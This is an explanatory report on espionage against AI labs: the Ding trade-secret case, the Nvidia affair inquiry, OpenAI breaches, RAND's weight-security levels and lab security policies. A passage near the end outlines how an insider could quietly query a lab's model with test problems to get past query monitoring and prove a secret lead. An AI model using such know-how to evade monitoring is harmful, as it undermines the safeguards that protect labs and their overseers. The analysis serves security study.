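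The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. American prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal, but a jury had convicted Ding of espionage before the acquittal, so an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. The court would have to decide whether any reasonable jury could have found the necessary intent.

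The US government has punished Ding's business contacts without going through a court. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions required only the department's own finding that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets since January 5, 2023. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

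MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Ding signed an agreement on November 20, 2023, giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both accounts could be accurate if the affiliate never paid, which is possible because Google caught Ding less than six weeks later.

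### What the files would have told a government

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anyone. If he had given all 14,000 pages to the Chinese government, they might have helped China catch up, and might also have revealed how far ahead Google was. The evidence on those two points is very different.

The two sides disagreed at trial about how much the files would help a competitor. Prosecutors said the files would let a reader "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate even parts of the system.

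The investors who turned Rongshu down had no stake in that argument. When they heard its pitch in April 2023, Ding had already made nearly all his uploads, yet one fund thought that many technical points were missing. He may have been withholding details, or he may have found that having the documents was not nearly enough to let him build the machine.

A government could do more with the stolen documents than a start-up with two full-time employees. It could give the chip designs to one company and the networking software to another, and wait years for results. The software might be useful first, because a country that cannot buy the best AI chips has to make larger numbers of weaker ones work together. The TPU designs would help only a company that could get such chips manufactured. The recruiter's warning applies to documents as well as engineers, because a method that depends on Google's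 other in-house technology may not work without it.

The files would have been much weaker evidence of a covert lead. They described how Google builds AI supercomputers. A foreign analyst could have used them to estimate how much computing power Google had, but not to learn what Google had done with it.

Suppose an analyst knows that a data centre holds 10,000 chips, but not whether they reach 20 or 60 percent of their theoretical speed when training a model. A stolen document that puts the figure at 40 percent removes a threefold uncertainty about how much training the data centre can do. That is useful, but the document contains nothing about how Google trains its models or how well they perform.

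The kind of secret Ding took was also unusually easy to reach. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said Google limited access to staff who needed the documents for their jobs, and the jury accepted that the company had protected them well enough to meet the legal standard. If the defence was right about the number, it matters a good deal to a foreign intelligence service, because wider access means more potential recruits. If one worker in 50,000 would copy files for the service, a group of 160,000 would contain about three such people. If only 50 people could see the test results of an unreleased model, the chance that any of them would help would be about one in a thousand.

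An intelligence service could have asked Ding directly how good Google's models were, but he would have been an unreliable source. He was a mid-level engineer who told investors that fewer than ten people in the world could build what he could. A biography that MiraclePlus published after his talk claimed that Google Research, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all using his platform. A source who exaggerates Google's achievements to sell his own is likely to cause a false alarm.

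### When prosecutors can prove a link to a state

Courts have found economic espionage in other cases, and a contract with a state-owned company helps prove it. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, obtained DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and supplied it to Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company. Prosecutors said the two sides signed contracts worth roughly $28 million between 1998 and 2011, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). A court convicted Liew in 2014 and sentenced him to 15 years. He had contracts with a state company while he was supplying the secrets, an overlap that Chhabria could not find in Ding's case.

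Prosecutors convicted the supplier but failed to convict the buyer, the state-owned company Pangang. They charged Pangang in 2012 and spent years arguing about whether they had served the summons properly and whether state ownership made the company immune. They won those arguments, and the trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the charges without explanation, and it cannot bring them again.

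A broker can make the link even harder to prove. In February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk and his company, Operation Zero, for dealing in trade secrets stolen from an American firm. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies this as the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, apparently the same law the department used against Zhisuan eight months later. A thief who sells to a broker may not know who the final customer is. If a government received the secret, but the thief neither intended nor knew that it would, he would not have committed economic espionage.

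The length of a prison sentence is also a poor guide to whether a state was involved. Chenguang Gong, another engineer in California, received 46 months for stealing technology for detecting missile launches, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. His sentence was almost four times Ding's, although his offence was theft of trade secrets, the same crime for which Ding's convictions stand.

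None of these cases concerned an AI model. When the jury convicted Ding in January, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. If that is correct, no American court had by then convicted anyone of economic espionage for taking model weights or training methods. This may be because nobody had stolen them for a foreign government, because the thieves avoided detection, or because the victims chose not to report the thefts.

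### Who ends up in court

Court records cover only thieves who were caught, and careless thieves are easier to catch. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 amateurs and 50 trained agents are stealing from AI companies, and that investigators catch 40 percent of the amateurs and 4 percent of the agents. The records would then cover 20 amateurs and two agents. Someone who relied on them alone would conclude that about nine in ten thieves were amateurs, when only half were. Ding's case fits this pattern, because he gave a public talk about the technology he had stolen.

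The thief also has to be somewhere US authorities can arrest him. If the tip about Ding had arrived two weeks later, he would already have been in Beijing, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. Prosecutors could still have published an indictment, but no jury would have tested its claims, and the public would know much less about what he took.

Victims and governments then decide which cases to pursue. Google reported Ding to the FBI. Another company might quietly dismiss an employee to avoid embarrassment, or because a trial would draw attention to the secrets. A government may stay silent to protect its own methods, as the United States did with the atomic spy Ted Hall.

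Cases about documents are also easier to prosecute, because prosecutors must identify the secret, prove that its owner protected it and show that the defendant took it. Google's logs had recorded Ding's uploads long before anyone looked at them. If he had told Yuan over dinner that Google had an unreleased model far ahead of anything on the market, he would have left no file or log. That remark could have been more useful than all 14,000 pages to a government trying to detect a covert lead, and it would probably never have led to a prosecution.

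## Intelligence officials' claims: the Nvidia inquiry and the warnings of 2026

An intelligence official who tells a reporter about a suspected spy does not have to prove the claim in court and can usually stay anonymous. Such officials were the source of the best-known claim of AI espionage in 2026, which concerned a woman close to the head of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most leading AI models. In the official account, she was at first an agent sending information to Beijing. By late November, less than four weeks later, she was a businesswoman in contact with Chinese intelligence who, as far as anyone could show, had told it nothing important.

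### How the claim changed

Alice Huang was an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and rents out the computing power to customers including the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, she had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, from late 2024 to early 2026.

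The espionage claim became public on October 29, 2026, in the New York Times. Swan, Haberman and colleagues, in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, wrote that American officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset and was sending information to Beijing. Officials had told President Trump roughly a year earlier, and he chose to do nothing. The reporters relied on anonymous sources briefed on classified surveillance. They could not determine what she had passed on, what it was worth to China, or which American agency was watching her.

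On November 7, a second New York Times report, *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, by Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, described a memo that had circulated among senior officials in the spring. The memo cited intelligence that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency, had recruited her to collect information on Huang. The ministry reportedly wanted to learn about American AI chips and perhaps get Nvidia to press for sales of its most advanced ones to China. Officials also feared that she could learn about Nvidia's business and Huang's views on chip policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Was Briefed on Alleged Chinese Intelligence Operation*.

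The Wall Street Journal's sources described the same memo differently. Its article, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Alice Huang Had Ties to China's Intelligence Network*, reported that the memo did not definitively call her a spy under orders to collect intelligence on him. The memo is classified, so the public can't tell which newspaper's sources summarised it better.

Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation on November 8. According to Hindustan Times, it also said it had no reason to think the affair had harmed national security or exposed the company's secrets. The board said this before the inquiry had produced any findings.

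Three days later Tatlow (2026), in *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, wrote that the MSS seemed to have "pulled off a massive intelligence coup". But on November 13 the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said his department had not concluded that Alice Huang was a spy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*. Jensen Huang had resigned the day before. The board reinstated him on November 23, after Trump pressed for his return and officials told Nvidia that he posed no security risk.

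Shortly before he returned, sources gave the New York Times more detail about her contacts, saying that she had been in touch with an MSS officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026 and that her business partner, Kang Wei, had worked with the same agency. The Straits Times also ran the story, as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026).

On November 24, officials from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies gave congressional staff a classified briefing. According to Hindustan Times' *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*, they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed Kang to spy on Huang, and no sign that she had disclosed anything significant. They described her as an asset of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). They said that the MSS had approached her for information, which Chinese law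 obliges citizens to provide, and that she had been in contact with the ministry during the affair.

Officials at the briefing said that they "still do not fully understand" her role, according to a New York Times passage in Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026). ABP Live's *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying* reports that they also left open the possibility that she had passed on intelligence after the relationship began.

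### Why officials disagreed

American officials broadly agreed that Alice Huang had been in contact with the MSS. Much of their disagreement was over whether this made her a spy. Some held that passing any information to China did, whatever her reasons. Others thought the links were circumstantial, because Chinese business leaders often have to stay in touch with the security services.

The word "asset" can therefore mean either a trained agent with a list of questions or a businesswoman who answers calls she can't safely refuse. To judge the damage, a reader needs to know what the MSS asked her, what she told it and whether she understood how it would use the answers. Jim Himes, the incoming chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that American intelligence agencies did not have clear answers to such questions.

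Her known contacts with the MSS began several months after the affair did, which weakly suggests that the agency noticed an opportunity and took it. According to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*, officials told the staff that the MSS may also have been watching her. But American agencies may have missed contacts before the first one they detected, in spring 2025.

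People on both sides of the dispute also had reasons to stress some facts over others, though any of them may have been telling the truth as they saw it. Factions in the Trump administration had been fighting over chip exports for two years, and an official who wanted tighter controls had an obvious reason to describe her as a spy. The first report appeared a month before Trump was due to visit China, where chip exports were likely to come up. The officials who briefed Congress worked for a president who had just helped Jensen Huang get his job back. They did not provide the spring memo, although both intelligence committees had asked for it, so the staff could not check the conclusion against some of the most sensitive evidence.

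*Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is selective in the other direction. It reports an FBI assessment that American intelligence did not show that she was an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. It also reports the CIA's view that the available evidence did not clearly show her passing sensitive national security information to China, but it leaves out her contacts with the MSS.

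China's embassy in Washington called the allegations "groundless smears and slanders". Megaspeed denies breaking American export laws and says that Alice Huang left the company on August 30, 2025. Reporters could not reach her for comment.

Jensen Huang never received a *defensive briefing*, a formal warning that a foreign intelligence service is targeting someone. Warning him might have tipped off the woman under surveillance, though Swan and colleagues could not establish whether that was why he wasn't briefed. Publication then revealed the surveillance to her and China's Ministry of State Security anyway, which probably made it much less useful.

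Trump knew of the concerns for about a year without acting. He was wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales and trade with China, and he later said of the memo that "it didn't make much of an impact on me". A government that learned in time of a rival's covert lead in AI could also be tempted to ignore the intelligence if its own companies depended on trade with that rival.

### The December hearings

Jensen Huang answered questions from House committee leaders behind closed doors on December 1 and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had "never provided sensitive or confidential information to her" and had not believed she was a spy.

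That denial depends on what he counts as sensitive. Nvidia had said in October that customers like Megaspeed received "ordinary business information" and no sensitive trade secrets. But such information can be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. For example, a rival state might be able to work out when a laboratory can start a larger training run from a delivery schedule that seems routine to the supplier.

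Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to the House committees on December 2, and lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Jensen Huang. According to one of them, Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job with Nvidia in China while he was travelling there with Trump. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to comment. The job would have been useful to a spy who wanted to influence Nvidia's lobbying. But Alice Huang had officially left Megaspeed the previous summer, so she may just have been looking for work.

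At the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. In October, Nvidia had still maintained that there was no evidence of this, so outsiders have reason to treat company denials as cautiously as leaks. Huang said that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia had tried to inspect shipments at Megaspeed but came to suspect that the company was hiding some of the boxes.

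Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements the Commerce Department allowed. Yet limited trade data suggest that Megaspeed and its affiliates kept buying Nvidia products in 2026, often through intermediaries. Both could be true if other companies resold the equipment.

No charges had been reported against Alice Huang, Jensen Huang or Megaspeed by early December 2026. The Justice Department was still running a criminal investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed, and a separate one into another buyer of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors do bring espionage cases when they think they have the evidence. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* (2026) reports that in late November they indicted a Chinese citizen for repeatedly travelling to the United States to collect intelligence while claiming to work for a think tank.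 An indictment is also only an accusation, but the defendant can challenge it in court.

### What someone close to Nvidia could learn

Even if the most alarming version of the story were true, Alice Huang would have been badly placed to detect a covert lead. A chip company knows who has ordered its chips, how many, when they will arrive, and what chips it plans to make in the future. A state could use this information about supply to estimate how much computing power its rivals will have next year.

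It is hard to infer a model's quality from that estimate. Suppose a spy learns that a laboratory will receive 100,000 chips in the spring. The laboratory might use anywhere from a fifth to four-fifths of them to train its next model and the rest to serve customers, a fourfold range. Its methods might be no better than its rivals' or a year ahead, and at the rate of improvement that Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated, a year's lead would be worth another factor of four. The same delivery could therefore mean a sixteenfold difference in how much the training achieves, and the spy would have no way to narrow that range.

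A mismatch between a laboratory's chip orders and its sales could be more informative. If the laboratory keeps ordering far more chips than its paying customers seem to need, it may be using a powerful model internally. But AI companies also buy chips ahead of expected demand, so such a mismatch would often be a false alarm.

Someone close to Nvidia's chief might also hear gossip about models. Laboratories compete for scarce chips, and one way to get them sooner is to tell the supplier that the next model will be extraordinary. That claim might be true, but it would be a sales pitch. By the time it reached an analyst in Beijing, it would have passed through Jensen Huang, Alice Huang and her contact at the MSS, none of whom had tested the model.

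The access would have been more useful for learning American intentions. In October 2025 Trump considered allowing Nvidia to sell a new generation of AI chips to China, until advisers including Secretary of State Marco Rubio talked him out of it. Jensen Huang spoke to Trump often, and early knowledge of that debate would have helped Chinese officials negotiate.

Influence is harder to demonstrate. Nvidia's chief had his own reasons to lobby for sales to China, which earn the company money, so his lobbying is almost no evidence that anyone manipulated him.

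Chips could erode an American lead much more than anything Alice Huang might have heard. Megaspeed's Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records. Megaspeed's internal documents show $13.3 billion in contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's Huang denies sharing secrets with suspected China spy*. Neither figure proves that any chips reached China illegally.

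Chinese companies can benefit from the hardware without bringing it into China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained of reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said it "doesn't matter to me whether she's a spy or not", because he thought the possible evasion of export controls was the bigger issue. He was probably right about the effect on China's AI progress, but a government that wants to know what its rivals can discover still needs to know whether she was a spy.

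### Official warnings about other routes

Officials also warned about less conspicuous ways of collecting AI secrets. They issued a bulletin in June 2026 about recruitment through job sites, and a further US bulletin followed in October. The Wall Street Journal describes MSS officers posing as headhunters online, using business pretexts and meeting overseas contacts in China.

In a typical approach, a supposed consultancy might pay an engineer to summarise published research, then ask for a comparison of several laboratories, and finally ask how the unreleased models at the engineer's own laboratory compare. Each request is only slightly more sensitive than the last, but the final answer would give a rival the status information it needs to detect a covert lead. If the engineer has seen the model, a message on a job site is therefore a greater threat to such a secret than a friendship with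 the head of a chip company. The official warnings do not establish how often the method works on AI researchers.

The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) summarises a September warning from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. MI5 said a research institute with links to China had funded academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. It suggested that more than 100 researchers might have helped without knowing.

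That figure is a count of people, so it is weak evidence of how many secrets they gave away. Academics publish most of their findings, so a funder may have seen them only a few months early. Unpublished work on security flaws could be more valuable. The institute might also have learned which researchers were talented, short of money or about to join a company. Few university researchers have access to a company's unreleased models, though some of their former students do.

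Figures in such warnings can also grow as people repeat them. The Korea Daily reports that, by the FBI's estimate, China's state-backed hackers outnumber the entire American cybersecurity workforce by at least 50 to one. That workforce numbers more than a million, so China would need over 50 million hackers. The claim appears to be a garbled version of testimony from January 2024, when Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that Chinese hackers outnumbered the FBI's own cyber staff by at least 50 to one.

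Estimates of China's intelligence workforce are similarly unreliable. The Korea Daily cites a European agency's figure of about 600,000 people for the MSS, the police ministry and military intelligence together. The Wall Street Journal gives 600,000 to 800,000 for the MSS alone. The two sources may be counting different kinds of staff, and neither gives the number who work on AI.

Security agencies have good reason to warn early, because the public will blame them more for missing a spy than for issuing an unnecessary warning. Suppose an agency thinks that missing a real threat is 20 times worse than warning about one that doesn't exist. It should then warn whenever it thinks the probability of a threat is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. The warning alone would therefore show only that the agency thought the threat at least about 5 percent likely, which is a much weaker claim than most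 headlines suggest. A warning that describes a particular method or names an organisation is more useful, because others can check it.

Some reports also say the FBI is short of staff, though this is disputed. The number of spies discovered depends on how many people are looking for them. If the bureau lost a fifth of its counterintelligence investigators and opened a fifth fewer cases as a result, the public record would look the same as if foreign spying had fallen by a fifth, but spies inside AI companies would have more time to find out what those companies were hiding.

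## Breaches and security reviews: how far AI labs have been penetrated

In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how the company designed its AI. The details came from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), The Star's reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the breach. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

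OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023, and Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* reports that they also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another state. The public found out in July 2024, because two people who knew about the breach spoke to reporters.

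The break-in is well established, and OpenAI did not dispute it in the article. It is less certain that the hacker was working alone, which is only what the executives believed. A private hacker can sell secrets to a government, directly or through a broker, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to find out whether this one had.

The breach may also have exposed a secret lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after using it internally for about six months. The exact date of the break-in isn't public, but if the hacker was reading the forum before the release, employees may have been discussing a model that outsiders had no way to judge. A foreign intelligence service could have learned how good it was from those conversations, without access to the model.

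### Other attempts, leaks and mistakes

State-backed groups have also tried to break into OpenAI. In October 2024 the company announced that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to its staff, according to Fortune (2024). If an employee had opened the attachment, the group could have copied data and taken screenshots. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails before they reached work accounts. This account comes from OpenAI, which can't report attacks it never noticed. The link to China is only suspected, and the Chinese government has repeatedly denied such accusations.

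Spies can also reach a laboratory through its suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report on securing American AI, mentions that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft that opened sensitive data on its cloud servers. Microsoft also provided OpenAI's computing. The hackers are known to have used Microsoft's systems against American government networks, but any theft from OpenAI is speculation. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites. The data included customers' names and email addresses, which could help someone write convincing fake emails but reveal nothing about unreleased models.

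The leak of access to xAI's internal models and the exposure of Anthropic's Mythos draft were mistakes, not break-ins, but a foreign intelligence service that was watching could have used both.

Model weights have leaked too. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In 2024, an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's early models. Both leaks started with people who had permission to use the model, and the public knows about them because the leakers published what they had, which a spy would not have done.

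### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels to describe how well a laboratory protects its weights, each named for the strongest attacker it should stop. RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies. The figures for attackers' people and money are rough upper limits for a single operation.

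| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with good access | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, a programme to catch insiders |
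| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The higher levels also require independent layers of security in case one fails. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

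The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters most for ordinary espionage. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. A lab at SL3 could therefore lose its weights to a state that ranked it only among its top 100 targets.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The standard is still under development, and its first revision, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), came out in May 2026.

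The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore useful as a common vocabulary, but nobody has tested them by counting how many attacks each one stops.

### What the developers say they can stop

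AI labs don't usually publish their security level. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, a security researcher says nobody has stated the current levels publicly. She also says some weights were still on researchers' own computers. Any lab that allowed this would have failed RAND's benchmark for security level 2 (SL2).

Anthropic has published more than most labs about its commitments. Its original policy, from 2023, was built on what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. In May 2025 it introduced a stricter standard, ASL-3, along with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the purpose as making models harder to misuse and their weights harder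 to steal. Anthropic's levels don't correspond to RAND's. The policy behind ASL-3 aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version set the security required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. When it made the change, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement on SL5 and suggested that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.

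This amounts to an admission that Anthropic can't promise to keep its model weights from a determined state. Companies rarely volunteer that their security is inadequate, which makes the admission more believable. But Anthropic was loosening its security commitments at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the difficulty.

In April Anthropic reported that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects in its safety plan. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and for redactions before publication. If the company shows them enough information, the reviewers could check security claims that the public has to take on trust.

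In 2024, Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on its safety framework's security scale of 0 to 4, according to *Situational Awareness*. Level 4 would have given it some chance against priority operations by the most capable states. Aschenbrenner thought DeepMind might still have had the best security of any AI laboratory, because it could use Google's.

### The Gladstone reviews

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises American government agencies, investigated AI companies in coordination with the State Department. They told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers worked on powerful models on their laptops at Starbucks, and that China was stealing American AI work "on a routine basis". They would not say which laboratories had which problems, because that might have exposed their sources.

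Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one source among many.

For their 2025 report, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former hackers for governments, and researchers and executives at leading laboratories. They concluded that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. Parts of the report are blacked out, and most of the sources are anonymous:

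| Claim | Basis | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| China has severely penetrated all the leading American laboratories | The assessment of a former defence official | Evidence from inside Chinese intelligence |
| States regularly stole the weights of leading models | Laboratory insiders, interviewed between 2022 and early 2024 | The name of a model and the date of a theft |
| Unpublished Google research reached university students in China | A former senior intelligence official, referring to secret cases | Copies of the research found in China |
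| Two security flaws would together have let someone reach and remove OpenAI's most valuable weights | A former OpenAI researcher, who says the company left them open for months | OpenAI's records |
| The authors heard about secret training runs as early as 2020 | Their own experience | Dated messages |

The claim about OpenAI's flaws is the most specific, and OpenAI could check it. But a flaw that would have allowed a theft isn't evidence that anyone used it, and the researcher didn't know whether OpenAI had since fixed the flaws.

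Some of the stories had passed through several people. One came from a former national security executive, who heard it from counterintelligence staff, who had heard it from the student in charge of a Berkeley dormitory. During a power cut there, Chinese students reportedly panicked because they could not make a compulsory check-in. The story may be true, but each retelling could have introduced errors, and the students may have been frightened for another reason.

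Harris and Harris also stress that many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whose families China can threaten. This gives China leverage, but it is not evidence that any particular researcher has given in. American law bars OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, and The Star cites policy researchers who think barring foreign talent could significantly slow American AI.

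The report also wrongly attributes the emails sent to OpenAI's staff to "Diplomatic Specter", when OpenAI had named the group SweetSpecter. This small error doesn't undermine the interviews, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that outsiders can't check. The report does acknowledge that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat, and it includes one researcher's disagreement with its account of why OpenAI's was poor.

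The brothers' experience is more useful for judging detection than their broader claims. They write that in 2020, as independent researchers, they heard about secret training runs, and that Silicon Valley gossip remained surprisingly reliable. If two well-connected outsiders could learn this much without recruiting anyone, an intelligence service probably could too. They also suggest that China may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

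### Aschenbrenner's warning in hindsight

Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024. While working at OpenAI, he had written to the board after the breach there that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He says the company accused him of leaking but that his dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI told the New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his later claims.

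*Situational Awareness* said that nobody needed an elaborate operation to steal the AI labs' secrets, because researchers talked about them at parties and passers-by could look through the office windows. It quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but he called this "my own assumption" and gave no evidence of a theft.

Aschenbrenner also predicted in June 2024 that unless security improved, the laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public still can't tell whether he was right. If a Chinese agency obtained a breakthrough and quietly passed it to a company, the company could present it as its own work. Such a prediction is hard to prove wrong, which is a reason to give it less weight, despite its confident tone.

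His best evidence that secrets can be kept comes from trading firms. Some keep their methods secret for years, although people in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. He thought that AI labs could also protect their secrets from ordinary industrial espionage, but would need government help against a state that made targeting them its first priority.

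### Protecting the weights does not hide the lead

Even perfect protection for the weights would leave most information about a laboratory's progress exposed. RAND's measures for SL4 include hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. With a limit of one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice, but copying ten pages of notes on the model's test results would take a fraction of a second.

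Software that lets employees use a model without copying its weights also does little to hide progress, because anyone who uses the model can see how good it is. A laboratory with a model that speeds up research will want hundreds of its researchers to use it, and each of them will then know roughly how large the lead is.

An employee working for a foreign intelligence service could also provide proof of a lab's secret progress. The service might supply 100 difficult problems that no public model can solve, and the employee could give them to the lab's model over several weeks, mixed in with ordinary work. The answers might fill half a megabyte, and the service could check them itself. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes query monitoring and limits on queries per user, but 100 technical questions from a researcher would look like ordinary research.

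RAND has since extended its scale from weights to methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 ways to steal methods, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, seducing an employee and questioning former staff. The 20 experts consulted consistently ranked human sources as the top threat. They rated several routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs, because these rely more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

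Information about a lab's progress is even harder to protect than its methods. An eavesdropper needs technical knowledge to pass on a training technique, but not to pass on a remark like "the new model does a month of my work in a day." Managers, lawyers, sales staff and security testers also need some idea of what an upcoming model can do, though few of them need to know how it works.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposed remedy is *compartmentalisation*, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. It would also protect status information, but it would be very burdensome. At the top two levels, they expect isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. Because these measures would slow a laboratory's own research, they may also shrink the lead it is trying to hide.

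Such restrictions might themselves attract attention. If 200 researchers stopped travelling to conferences in the same month, a rival would notice, much as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers.

### Estimating the intrusions that nobody noticed

The small number of proven thefts is compatible with good security and with very bad security. Two invented cases show why:

| | Few intrusions | Many intrusions |
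|---|---|---|
| Successful intrusions by states | 2 | 25 |
| Share that laboratories notice | 70% | 20% |
| Share of those that become public | 70% | 20% |
| Expected number of public cases | 1 | 1 |

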